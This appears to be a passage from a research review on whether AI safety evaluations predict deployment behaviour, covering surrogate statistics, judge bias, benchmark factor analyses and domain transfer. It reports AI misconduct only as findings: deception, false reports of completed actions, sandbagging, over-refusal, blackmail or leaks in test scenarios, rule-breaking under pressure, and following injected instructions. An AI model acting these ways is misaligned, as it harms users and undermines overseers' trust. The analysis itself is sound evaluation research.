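The covariance needs no correction if the two errors are unrelated. In medical trials they are usually related because both come from the same patients. A developer's core tests and real users are separate samples, so there is no reason to expect a chance error in one to appear in the other.

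A developer loses this advantage if it computes the score from the same live conversations it uses to measure the outcome. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors raised the estimated R² from 0.6 to 0.98. About 12% of shipped changes then failed to improve the outcome, above the 10% limit.

The correction can also go wrong if the record contains only changes that passed an earlier check. Such changes have similar scores, so the observed variance may be barely larger than the error variance. Subtracting the error variance then leaves a denominator near zero, and the formula can produce an impossible R² above 1. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the standard fix for such results gives an R² of 1 when the true value is 0.6. This is a serious concern for safety tests because developers try not to release models that fail them. OpenAI, for example, has no record of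 how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved with ordinary ChatGPT users. Schultzberg describes a statistical correction, but it requires knowing the rule that determined which changes entered the record.

### When the judge treats the two versions differently

More test tasks reduce random noise, but they do not correct a biased judge. The bias does little harm if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both versions. For example, if it passes 90% of good outputs and fails 95% of bad ones, every true effect shrinks by the same factor, 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85, and the R² does not change.

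The danger is that the judge's accuracy may differ between the versions. For example, the true share of good outputs might rise from 63% to 65% while the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good outputs, perhaps because it penalises their style.

- **Old version:** 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55% of outputs pass.
- **New version:** 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30% of outputs pass.

A real gain of 2 points now looks like a loss of 0.25 points. If the developer knows only that the judge's error rates differ by at most 3 points between versions, the true effect could range from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

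For safety, mistaking a decline for an improvement is worse than the opposite error. Suppose the true share of good outputs falls from 65% to 63%. The judge passes 90% of good outputs from both versions, but it catches only 90% of the new version's bad outputs, compared with 95% of the old version's. The pass rate then rises from 60.25% to 60.40%, so the developer sees a slight improvement.

Differences of this size are realistic. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 outputs in other styles without changing their meaning. Human reviewers gave the rewritten outputs almost exactly the same labels as before. But when the outputs read like stories, one widely used safety judge missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. It also wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones, down from 22%. Another judge, LLaMA Guard, missed 2% of the harmful stories,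 down from 4% of the originals, so the problem depends on the judge.

Suppose a developer used the weaker judge to compare an old model that writes plainly with a new one that writes like a storyteller. If harmful outputs rose from 10% to 12%, the share that the judge flagged would fall from about 29% to 20%. These judges are now old, but the developer can check a current one by having human experts label a sample of outputs from each version, then comparing the judge's error rates on the two samples. A sample from the old version alone would not reveal the difference in error rates.

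### Pooling different kinds of change

An intervention class is a set of changes that share one relation between safety test scores and behaviour in deployment. Developers have few past changes of any one kind, so they will be tempted to combine data from prompt edits, new training and new models. As with drug classes, the combined data can show a relation that doesn't hold within any single class.

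Schultzberg's example has two equally common classes. In the first, changes lower both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, and in the second they raise both by 3. Within each class, both effects have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, so the R² is 0. When the developer combines the classes, the distance between their averages adds 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance:

R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

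Another simulation shows the harm in pooling different classes of change. The R² is 0.72 for changes that resemble prompt edits, 0.02 for changes that resemble swaps of the underlying model, and 0.27 for the two classes combined. When Schultzberg applied the combined rule to model swaps with a risk limit of 5%, nearly 11% of the shipped changes failed to improve the outcome. A rule based on model swaps alone would have required the score to rise by 13.5 points and sent every swap to an A/B test.

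Separating known classes does not protect against unknown ones. In another simulation, a fifth of the changes came from a hidden group in which the score was only weakly related to the outcome. The estimated R² for the whole set was close to the true value (0.34 versus 0.33), but 26% of shipped changes failed to improve the outcome, well above the 10% limit.

Comparisons across many models carry an extreme form of the same risk. Newer models may score higher on the core tests and also behave better in clinics because they are better models in general. The resulting high correlation across ten years of models would not show that the core score can distinguish two candidate versions built in the same month.

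### Results from real products

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of experiments from 2013 to 2015 in which a news website randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. Excluding faulty and very small experiments left 183, each with one headline change. The surrogate was an LLM judge's rating, from 0 to 100, of how clearly a headline described what readers would get. The outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

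The corrected R² was 0.023. Noise would have reduced a true R² by only about a third, so it cannot explain a value this low. The threshold for shipping was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible change is 100, so all 183 changes had to go to an A/B test. Analysing ten kinds of headline change separately did not help. The highest R² was 0.15, and with only 9 to 27 changes in each group, none of the relations was clearly different from zero.

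The experiment is limited evidence about safety tests because its outcome is clicks. Schultzberg also chose a judge that measured something other than clicks, and a vague headline may attract clicks because it withholds the point. The result does show that an accurate measurement can be useless for predicting an outcome, and that the rule then relies on real trials instead of approving changes on weak evidence.

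Other companies have found much stronger relations. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tested successive versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Versions that failed fewer of the bank's own tests also received better ratings from customers. The two versions with the largest improvements cut the failure rate by about 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the customer rating by about 37 points. Another version barely improved on either measure.

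This is close to the evidence that trial-level surrogacy requires, but it is weaker than it looks. There were only about ten versions, and the bank compared them all with the same starting version, so an error in measuring the starting version would affect every point. The starting version could not look up a delivery or replace a card, but later ones could, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between agents with tools and agents without them. The bank also used the tests to discard unpromising versions before customers saw them, so it has no customer results for those versions.

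*A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that proposes product strategies. It reports correlations of 0.67 to 0.74 between an LLM's scores for the strategies and their results in A/B tests, or an R² of about 0.45 to 0.55. In both cases the outcome was commercial performance or customer satisfaction. Until a replacement card fails to arrive, a customer may be very satisfied with an agent that falsely reports having sent it.

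### The rule in the clinic

For the developer with three core tests, the outcome is misbehaviour in the clinic, so a benefit is a fall in the misbehaviour rate. The new version raised the core score by 6 points. Suppose the developer has a long record of similar changes, with these invented figures:

- The core score rose by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 3.
- Misbehaviour fell by 2 cases per 10,000 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 10.
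- The true R² is 0.6, and the standard error of a new core score is 1 point.

The threshold at 10% risk is then 3.9 points, so the new version passes. It is predicted to cause about 14 fewer cases of misbehaviour per 10,000 tasks, with a 2% chance that misbehaviour does not fall. If R² were only 0.2, the threshold would be 8.2 points and the developer would have to run a trial in the clinic.

A limit of 10% may be reasonable for a support agent, but a hospital could well insist on 1%. The threshold would then be 6.9 points even with an R² of 0.6, and the new version would fall short of it. The rule also treats a tiny increase in misbehaviour the same as a large one. A hospital might prefer to limit the risk of an increase above some tolerable size, particularly if the new version is better at its work in other ways.

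The middle option, a trial, is also much harder in a clinic than on a website. A website counts clicks automatically, but experts may have to read the clinic's records to find misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves in 50 of every 10,000 tasks, reviewing 5,000 records for each version measures the effect of a change with a standard error of about 14 cases per 10,000. The noise in the measured effect then has twice the variance of the true effects. With 50,000 records for each version, the standard error falls to about 4.5. The developer would need such results for many past changes before it could use the rule, and would need separate sets of results for the law office and the coding agent.

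The rule also assumes that the next change belongs to the same class as the earlier ones. A developer whose record consists of small adjustments to one model could not use the rule to approve a model trained from scratch. Once the developer ships changes without a trial, it stops learning how those changes turn out unless it still runs trials on a random sample of them.

### Simulated users

Another approach replaces the trial's human participants with language models. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) treats a simulated user's response as a surrogate for a real user's. This restores the common unit, because for each real user in a past experiment, the developer can generate a simulated user with the same characteristics and compare the two responses.

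The method works like the surrogate index, with simulated responses in place of early measurements. Researchers use an experiment on humans to estimate a function μ, which gives the average human outcome for each simulated response and set of user characteristics. They then let simulated users try both versions, convert each response with μ, and take the difference between the two averages. Because μ corrects differences in scale, the language model does not have to imitate people exactly. But the simulated response must meet Prentice's fourth criterion, and the relation between simulated and human responses must be the same in the new setting as in the experiment.

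Persson and colleagues tested this on 417 experiments from the same headline archive, each comparing a headline that was a question with one that was not. Among human visitors, questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The language model's own predictions gave a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect. Two flexible methods of estimating μ raised this share to 62% and 68%.

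The researchers conclude that these methods close the gap, because the remaining difference is within sampling error. But that error is large enough that the better of the two methods could still be missing most of the human effect. Tests of Prentice's fourth criterion have the same weakness.

The language model in this study came closer to human behaviour than the judge in Schultzberg's headline experiment, although both were GPT-4o-mini. One likely reason is that Persson and colleagues asked the model to predict clicks, whereas Schultzberg asked the judge to rate clarity. The comparison is loose, because one study estimated the average effect of a single kind of change and the other tested whether scores predict which changes work.

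Persson and colleagues also propose a check on past experiments. If the fourth criterion holds and μ is accurate, the average converted response should match the average human outcome in each group. If they differ, the method fails for those experiments. Even if they match, the method may not work for a new kind of change.

A developer could simulate doctors who bring prescriptions to the old and new versions, and use records from the clinic to estimate μ. Long conversations would make this harder because, as Li notes, small differences between simulated and real users can grow from one turn to the next. A domain that does not exist yet has no human records for estimating μ. Persson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are hardest to justify where simulated users would save the most work.

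## Do models that pass one safety test pass the others?

Few developers have the record of past changes that Schultzberg's rule requires. Published safety scores are much easier to come by, because researchers regularly run dozens of models through the same tests. These scores suggest a shortcut. If a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, a developer may need only a few tests. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

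1. Safety behaviours correlate across models. A model that is more honest than its rivals also tends to be harder to misuse, and so on.
2. A single general factor explains these correlations, in the way that psychologists use general intelligence to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.
3. A few well-chosen tests measure this factor accurately.
4. Those tests therefore predict how a model will do on all the others, including tests nobody has written yet.

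The first premise holds for some collections of tests and fails for others. The second is weaker still.

### A general factor in 37 behaviours

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) provide the best evidence for the argument. They tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as flattering the user, protecting privacy and accepting shutdown. In many scenarios a simulated user applies more pressure if the model begins to give way. An LLM judge scored each behaviour from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary).

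About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and the average correlation was 0.54. Petrova and Burden used principal component analysis to find out how much of the variation in scores a single dimension could capture. They rescaled the 37 scores so that each had a variance of 1 across the models, which made the total variance 37. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models when the squared weights add up to 1. Its variance was 22.28, or 60.2% of the total. The second component, the next-largest pattern uncorrelated with the first, accounted for 7.8%.

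Even random scores have a largest component, so researchers need to know how large it would be by chance. In parallel analysis, they generate random scores many times for the same number of models and behaviours, and keep only components larger than nearly all the random ones. Only the first component exceeded the cut-off of 5.34, and it did so easily.

This is good evidence of one large factor, but weaker evidence that there is only one. The first component leaves a variance of 14.7 for all the others, so a second would have to account for more than a third of that to reach 5.34. The 60.2% also adds little to the first premise, because if every pair of behaviours correlated at exactly 0.54, the first component's share would be (1 + 36 × 0.54)/37, or 55%, whatever the reason for the correlations.

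A behaviour's loading is its correlation with the component. Loadings ranged from 0.963 for strategic deception to 0.232 for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Nearly all models scored close to the maximum on sandbagging, which left little variation to correlate with the component.

Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, but with 24 models, its loading of −0.113 is indistinguishable from zero. The simpler reading is that scores on the other behaviours barely predict self-preservation. Petrova and Burden instead suggest a real tension, since an agent has to persist with its goals to be useful but let people interrupt it to be safe.

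### How well three tests would predict a fourth

Suppose the first two premises are true and every pair of behaviours correlates at r = 0.54. If a developer averages the scores on k tests, the share of the variation in another behaviour that this average explains is

R² = k r² / (1 + (k − 1) r)

| Number of tests | Variation explained in another behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 5 | 46% |
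| 10 | 50% |
| 36 | 53% |

These results support the third premise. Three tests explain most of the variation that 36 would, so if a general factor exists, a small set can measure it. The results support the conclusion less well, because even 36 tests leave almost half of the variation in the 37th unexplained. With three tests, the typical error in predicting another behaviour is still about three-quarters of what it would be with no tests.

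Petrova and Burden suggest that future evaluations might use fewer behaviours as proxies, and that a general score might predict behaviours nobody has tested, but they tried neither.

A correlation also shows only how models compare with each other. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score of the 24 models. It scored 4.88 in the category of harmful requests and related dangers, but only 4.03 in robustness, which covers jailbreaks and similar attacks. Robustness was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. A developer who knew only that a model ranked first overall could not tell whether it resisted attacks well enough for use in a hospital.

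### Refusal and truthfulness come apart

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the second premise in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected answers from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, which are published sets of test items with a scoring rule. For the 134 models with complete scores, they estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for factors that could explain the correlations between benchmarks.

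One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Its RMSEA, a standard measure of misfit, was 0.32, and values above about 0.1 usually count as poor. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77% with a good fit on another standard measure. One factor is clearly too few, but the researchers are not certain whether two or three is right.

The first of the three factors is called refusal strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests on the HarmBench benchmark also tended to refuse more on SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. The same models tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can therefore raise its score on harmful requests by refusing more of everything.

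If the developer with three core tests trained its model to be more cautious, the model would score higher on the refusal test but might also refuse a doctor's legitimate question about a lethal dose. A single average can hide this trade-off even within one benchmark. WildJailbreak contains both harmful and harmless prompts, and Ai2, a research institute, found that results on the harmful ones mostly reflect safety, while results on the harmless ones mostly reflect general reasoning.

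The second factor, truthfulness, correlated with refusal strictness at only 0.01. On this evidence, a test of refusal cannot stand in for a test of truthfulness. The third factor, contextual harm, correlated with refusal strictness at 0.65.

These labels call for caution because the factors may partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored. The four benchmarks that define refusal strictness all use a language model as the judge, the two behind contextual harm use a program that looks for set phrases, and the two behind truthfulness use smaller trained scoring models. One of the "truthfulness" benchmarks, Do-Not-Answer, actually consists of harmful requests. However, the scoring method cannot explain the trade-off between the two kinds of refusal, because the benchmarks on both sides of it use language models as judges.

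A single factor does seem to be enough for narrower questions. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied only whether models refuse harmful requests, across 18 types of harm and ten languages. The first component was 7.4 times as large as the second, about the same ratio as in Petrova and Burden's data. Models that refused one type of harmful request generally refused the others. On a second set of prompts, the ratio fell to 3.3, barely above the usual minimum of 3 for a single factor. The sample was also smaller than it looks, because the 61 "test-takers" were 16 models run at different settings.

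### Tests with the same name, and tests of agents

If safety tests measured one thing, tests meant to measure the same concept should agree especially well. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, analysing 48 of the benchmarks after excluding those that were too easy or sensitive to formatting. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection often did not, and many correlations within each of these groups were close to zero or negative.

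Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. BBQ, a bias benchmark, includes questions such as which of two people is strong, where the right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model.

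Desai and colleagues do not conclude that safety benchmarks are badly made. Refusal or bias may instead have many parts that need not go together. Either way, a developer hoping to run fewer tests cannot assume that a model that passes one will pass the others.

Tests of AI agents, which use tools and act over several steps, agree even less. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four such tests. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks to carry out. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, and record whether it follows them. ODCV-Bench pressures the agent to meet a performance target and records whether it breaks rules to do so. The table gives unsafe scores, in per cent, for four of the models.

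| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 67 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest of the twelve on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured agreement between the tests using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the tests rank the models identically and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. For the eleven models with complete data, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about −0.2 between tests.

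That figure is limited evidence. On InjecAgent, ten of the eleven models had an unsafe score of zero, so the test hardly ranked them. AgentHarm used only 50 tasks, and the models' confidence intervals all overlap except Grok 4.20's. The individual reversals are better evidence because the gap between 40% and 100% on AgentDojo is far too large to be due to chance, and the models ranked in much the same order in four of that benchmark's five simulated workplaces.

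Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared 18 models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise risks in records of other agents' actions. When they added two knowledge tests, the median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, and parallel analysis retained no factors.

One strong correlation did appear, of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks, after adjustment for the models' knowledge. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so their agreement resembles that between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

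### Why the studies disagree

Petrova and Burden found an average correlation of 0.54 across very different behaviours, while the studies that combined existing benchmarks found far less agreement. Several differences between the studies probably contribute to this gap.

Scores on different behaviours may correlate partly because of the judge. Petrova and Burden used the same judge and the same 1–5 scale for all 37 behaviours, and produced many of the scenarios with the same software. If the judge favours a careful, articulate style, a model that writes that way will score better on every behaviour. The judge's scores correlated well with those of human raters (0.84), but the judge and the humans seldom agreed on which specific failings a model had shown, which is what one would expect if an overall impression influenced the scores. Desai and colleagues found a similar effect across benchmarks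 of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. How well two benchmarks agreed could be predicted from whether both used an LLM judge, but not from whether they were said to measure the same concept.

Another possible explanation is the small number of models. Wang and colleagues first found what looked like a clear trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even with 18 models, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the agent studies do not rule out a moderate general factor. Too few test items is a less likely explanation, because random halves of the items in each benchmark ranked the models almost identically.

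A model's result also depends on the scoring rule. A model that calls every record unsafe without reading it gets a headline score of 0.69 on R-Judge, higher than five of 21 real models. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, a study of 26 small models by Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), judges gave 1 for a safe response, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for an ambiguous one. Under this rule, a model that refuses half of all harmful requests and obeys the other half averages 0.5, the same as one that produces only gibberish. Ambiguous verdicts were so common that the rankings changed considerably depending on how the researchers counted them.

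The tests also cover different failures, and this is probably the main reason. Training a model not to obey harmful requests, for example, need not stop it from obeying an instruction hidden in an email or cheating to meet a target. Separately built benchmarks that correlate highly mostly test the same narrow behaviour in the same format.

### Capability as a common cause

Safety scores may also rise together because another factor, most obviously capability, raises them all. A more capable model interprets instructions more accurately, makes fewer factual errors and is more likely to detect a trick.

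Safetywashing means presenting general progress in AI capability as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of capability and computing power across dozens of chat models, and found that many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability.

In Petrova and Burden's data, the general factor correlated at 0.72 with an index of capability across the 19 models that had one. Capability therefore accounts for about 52% of the variation in the factor. If it affects the 37 behaviours only through the factor, a rough calculation shows what would remain among equally capable models. Capability contributes 0.52 × 0.54 = 0.28 to the average correlation, which leaves

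(0.54 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.36

So capability does not explain everything, but at a correlation of 0.36, three tests explain only 23% of the variation in another behaviour, instead of 42%.

A developer choosing between two versions of similar capability is in this position. When capability differs, the more capable model does not necessarily behave better. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at difficult tasks but worse than its predecessor on deception. In Wang and colleagues' main sample, models with more knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (0.44). In a larger sample of 40 models, the correlation between knowledge and blackmail or leaks was weaker, at 0.16.

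A model can also appear safe because it lacks skill, since AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with little knowledge, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, but it was the worst at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge and the second worst at resisting hidden instructions. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect inability rather than restraint.

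The company that trained a model is another common cause of its scores on different safety tests. Three of the top four models in Petrova and Burden's ranking came from Anthropic and the bottom three from Mistral. A company that invests heavily in safety training probably works on honesty, refusal and manipulation, so the scores would rise together even if training on one had no effect on the others. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility.

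### Shorter versions of the same test

Researchers have made progress in shortening individual benchmarks without changing their results, but this does not show that a few tests can replace many.

The method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the item separates better models from worse ones. The probability of a safe response is

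P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

and the information that the item provides about the model's ability is a² P (1 − P). For an item with a = 2, this is 1 when the model has an even chance of passing. It is only 0.08 when the model passes 98% of the time. Choosing items near the model's own level therefore saves a great deal of testing. In adaptive testing, a computer updates its estimate of the ability after each answer and picks the next item accordingly.

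Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each of their factors, using less than 2% of the full set of items in total. They chose the items using three-quarters of the models and checked the tests on the rest. The short tests ranked those remaining models almost as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. For several individual benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a similar reduction in items, about a hundredfold, on benchmarks whose items differ widely in how sharply they distinguish between models, and smaller reductions where the items are more alike.

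Part of this success depends little on how the items were selected. Twenty-five items chosen at random ranked the models with correlations of 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87. With 50 items, random selection estimated the full score at least as well as adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks.

A short test of this kind predicts the score on the longer test its items came from. It also has the longer test's flaws, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues state that it "does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment". For example, a 25-item version of HarmBench would be no better than HarmBench at predicting whether a model invents a court ruling.

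Shortening a test also has a drawback that matters more for safety than for school exams. Researchers drop items that every model passes, because those items don't help rank the models. But a developer may care a great deal about such an item, because the next model could be the first to fail it.

### Why correlation across models is not surrogacy

Even if future studies of many models found a strong general factor, using several judges and holding capability constant, a developer could not use it to approve a new version. Correlations across models are the wrong comparison for that decision.

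In the invented example below, three companies each release an old and a new model. Higher scores are better on both tests.

| Company | Test 1: old → new | Test 2: old → new |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 → 64 | 55 → 52 |
| B | 75 → 79 | 70 → 67 |
| C | 90 → 94 | 85 → 82 |

Across the six models, scores on the two tests correlate at 0.96. Yet every new release scored 4 points higher on Test 1 and 3 points lower on Test 2 than the same company's previous model. A customer choosing between companies could therefore safely use either test, but a company could not take a higher Test 1 score as evidence that its new model had also improved on Test 2.

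Trial-level surrogacy concerns the effects of interventions. Models from different companies differ in data, size, training and age all at once, so comparing them is an extreme form of pooling different kinds of change.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tested ten models in ten languages, found a correlation that disappears in this way. Across the 100 combinations, better general knowledge went with fewer successful attacks, at a correlation of −0.47. After each model's average and each language's average were removed, the correlation was −0.03, so the overall pattern came from differences between models and between languages. The study compared languages rather than versions of a model, but the same caution applies to versions.

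Individual-level surrogacy is missing too, because there is no treatment whose effect the surrogate could carry.

At most, a correlation across models supports the claim that two tests rank existing models similarly, and even this may not last. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* points out that factor analysis results are valid only for the models and data used. A new training method could raise refusal scores without affecting honesty, and the old correlation would then mislead anyone who relied on it.

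Better evidence would come from following successive versions of the same models to see whether a gain on one test brings gains on the others. Petrova and Burden list this as future work. Such a study would still measure test scores rather than behaviour in real use.

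## Do safety results carry over to medicine, law, finance and agent work?

Even if general safety tests agreed with each other, a hospital would still need to know how a model behaves there. Researchers have started to test models in specialised domains, but "domain" can mean either a professional setting, such as a clinic or a bank, or a type of harm, such as fraud or illegal surveillance. One setting can involve many types of harm. A model in a clinic might leak a patient's records or report a check it never ran, and a low rate of one does not imply a low rate of the other.

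Some researchers compare existing models across domains. Others train a model and measure how its behaviour changes in other domains, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. All the studies below use another test or a simulation as the outcome, not the rate of misbehaviour in real use.

### Professional settings

*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 2,635 requests for help with misconduct, based on the professional codes of American doctors and lawyers and of financial analysts. In one, the user asks how best to present only the profitable years in a performance report. A request entered the set only if three reviewers trained in the field agreed that it broke a rule. Two LLM judges then scored the answers of 19 models from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full help).

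Two general models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused reliably in all three fields. Open-weight general models did worse, often refusing at first and then describing tactics the user could misuse. Several models specialised in law or finance were the least safe. When asked how to leak client information to the press, the legal model DISC-LawLLM suggested encrypted messaging apps. But specialised models differed, even within one field. The finance model FinGPT refused to help with a misleading performance report, while FS-LLaMA, another finance model, was willing to.

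These results do not establish that specialising a model makes it less safe. Many of the specialised models were small, and Hui and colleagues compared them with general models of other sizes and origins, not with the same models before specialist training. The general models' results do suggest that refusal carries over between professions, at least when a request plainly breaks a professional rule. For the developer with three core tests, this would be mildly reassuring about refusal, but it is not evidence about whether the model invents court rulings.

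The researchers also checked that models weren't earning good scores by refusing everything. No model refused more than 1.2% of the 2,000 harmless questions in each field. This was an easy check, because the questions came from collections that test knowledge and calculation. A doctor's legitimate question about a lethal dose would be much harder to tell from a harmful one.

*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) covers more settings and a different kind of misbehaviour. It puts models in a manager's role in 11 business domains and makes them choose between an option that meets the business goal but exposes people to harm, such as minor injuries to farm workers, and a safe option that performs worse. In control scenarios, the only harm is to cheap objects such as furniture, so a model that still gives up the business goal is being too cautious.

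The overall score is the harmonic mean of two percentages. H is how often the model avoids harming people, and C is how often it pursues its goal when only objects are at risk:

score = 2HC / (H + C)

Claude Sonnet 4 had an H of 96% and a C of 13%, for a score of 23. GPT-4o had an H of 44% and a C of 97%, for a score of 61. GPT-4o scored higher even though it chose to harm people in more than half of the scenarios. The table shows the scores of four models in four of the domains.

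| Domain | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 48 | 62 | 69 | 33 |
| Law | 48 | 63 | 65 | 42 |
| Finance | 61 | 74 | 54 | 30 |
| Social media | 61 | 60 | 32 | 6 |

Simhi and colleagues conclude that the business domain has no systematic effect. This is fair for the models as a group, since social media was GPT-4o's best domain and GPT-5's worst. However, the two most cautious models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both scored lowest on social media and highest on healthcare, law and AI.

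Even this pattern may not reflect harm to people. These two models nearly always avoided such harm, so their scores depended mostly on how often they gave up a business goal to protect furniture. The combined score cannot show whether a model would harm people more often in a hospital than in a bank.

### Types of harm

The type of harm made a much clearer difference in *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026). Bugaud wrote 20 scenarios in each of seven areas of wrongdoing and gave them to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. In one version of each scenario, the user asks the model to identify the harm, and in the other, the user asks for help committing it. The table shows how often the models gave substantial help, and how often a model that had recognised the harm in a scenario still helped with it.

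| Type of harm | Gave substantial help | Recognised the harm but helped |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 15% | 4% |
| Corruption | 22% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 25% | 14% |
| Election manipulation | 25% | 14% |
| Labour abuses | 50% | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 70% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 86% | 79% |

One of the models, Google's Gemma 3, complied with 44% of the requests overall, but with only 8% of those about trafficking and 93% of those about surveillance. The overall rate is a poor estimate of the rate for either topic.

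Differences between topics matter less when comparing models. If every model were 50 points more willing to help with surveillance than with trafficking, a test on trafficking would still identify the safer model. The models' rankings were partly consistent across topics, with an average correlation of 0.68 between pairs of topics, though five models are too few to measure this well.

Models reacted differently to the same scenarios, which is a harder problem for a surrogate. In Bugaud's breakdown of the variation in results, 36% came from the topic, 26% from the scenario within a topic and 15% from the model's general tendency to comply. The remaining 24% came from particular combinations of model and scenario, together with chance variation between answers. A model's overall record was therefore a weak guide to how it would compare with other models on a single scenario.

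These figures depend on the choice of topics and wording. Bugaud deliberately picked some harms that American criminal law covers closely and others that it hardly covers, so the spread is probably wider than for a random set of topics. The requests about surveillance and scientific fraud also used more engineering language, such as "design" and "pipeline", so some of the apparent effect of topic may be an effect of phrasing. Even within the labour scenarios, compliance ranged from 0% for exploiting migrants to 84% for monitoring workers.

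Five commercial models were much safer when Bugaud gave them the same scenarios through GitHub Copilot, a coding product with its own instructions and filters. Average compliance ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1. Most rates were zero, which leaves little to compare, but a low average can hide a serious weakness in a modern model too. GPT-5.2 helped with 40% of the requests about scientific fraud but only 4% of those about surveillance.

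In a core test set, testing whether a model recognises wrongdoing is a poor substitute for testing whether it avoids it. The last column of the table shows that in 79% of the surveillance cases, a model correctly identified the harm when asked to analyse it but helped when asked to take part. Simhi and colleagues found a similar gap. Their models' ratings of which option was more harmful broadly matched people's, yet many models still chose the harmful option.

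### Changing the software around the model

A model can also behave differently when a customer builds it into other software, such as a scaffold. A scaffold is a program that calls a model repeatedly, for example to divide up a task or check a draft. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The four benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (flattering the user's opinions) and whether models refuse the right requests.

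Two of the scaffolds had little effect on safety on average. One lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator, and the other has a second copy of the model criticise the first one's answer. Each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call of the model and combines the results. It lowered the share by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

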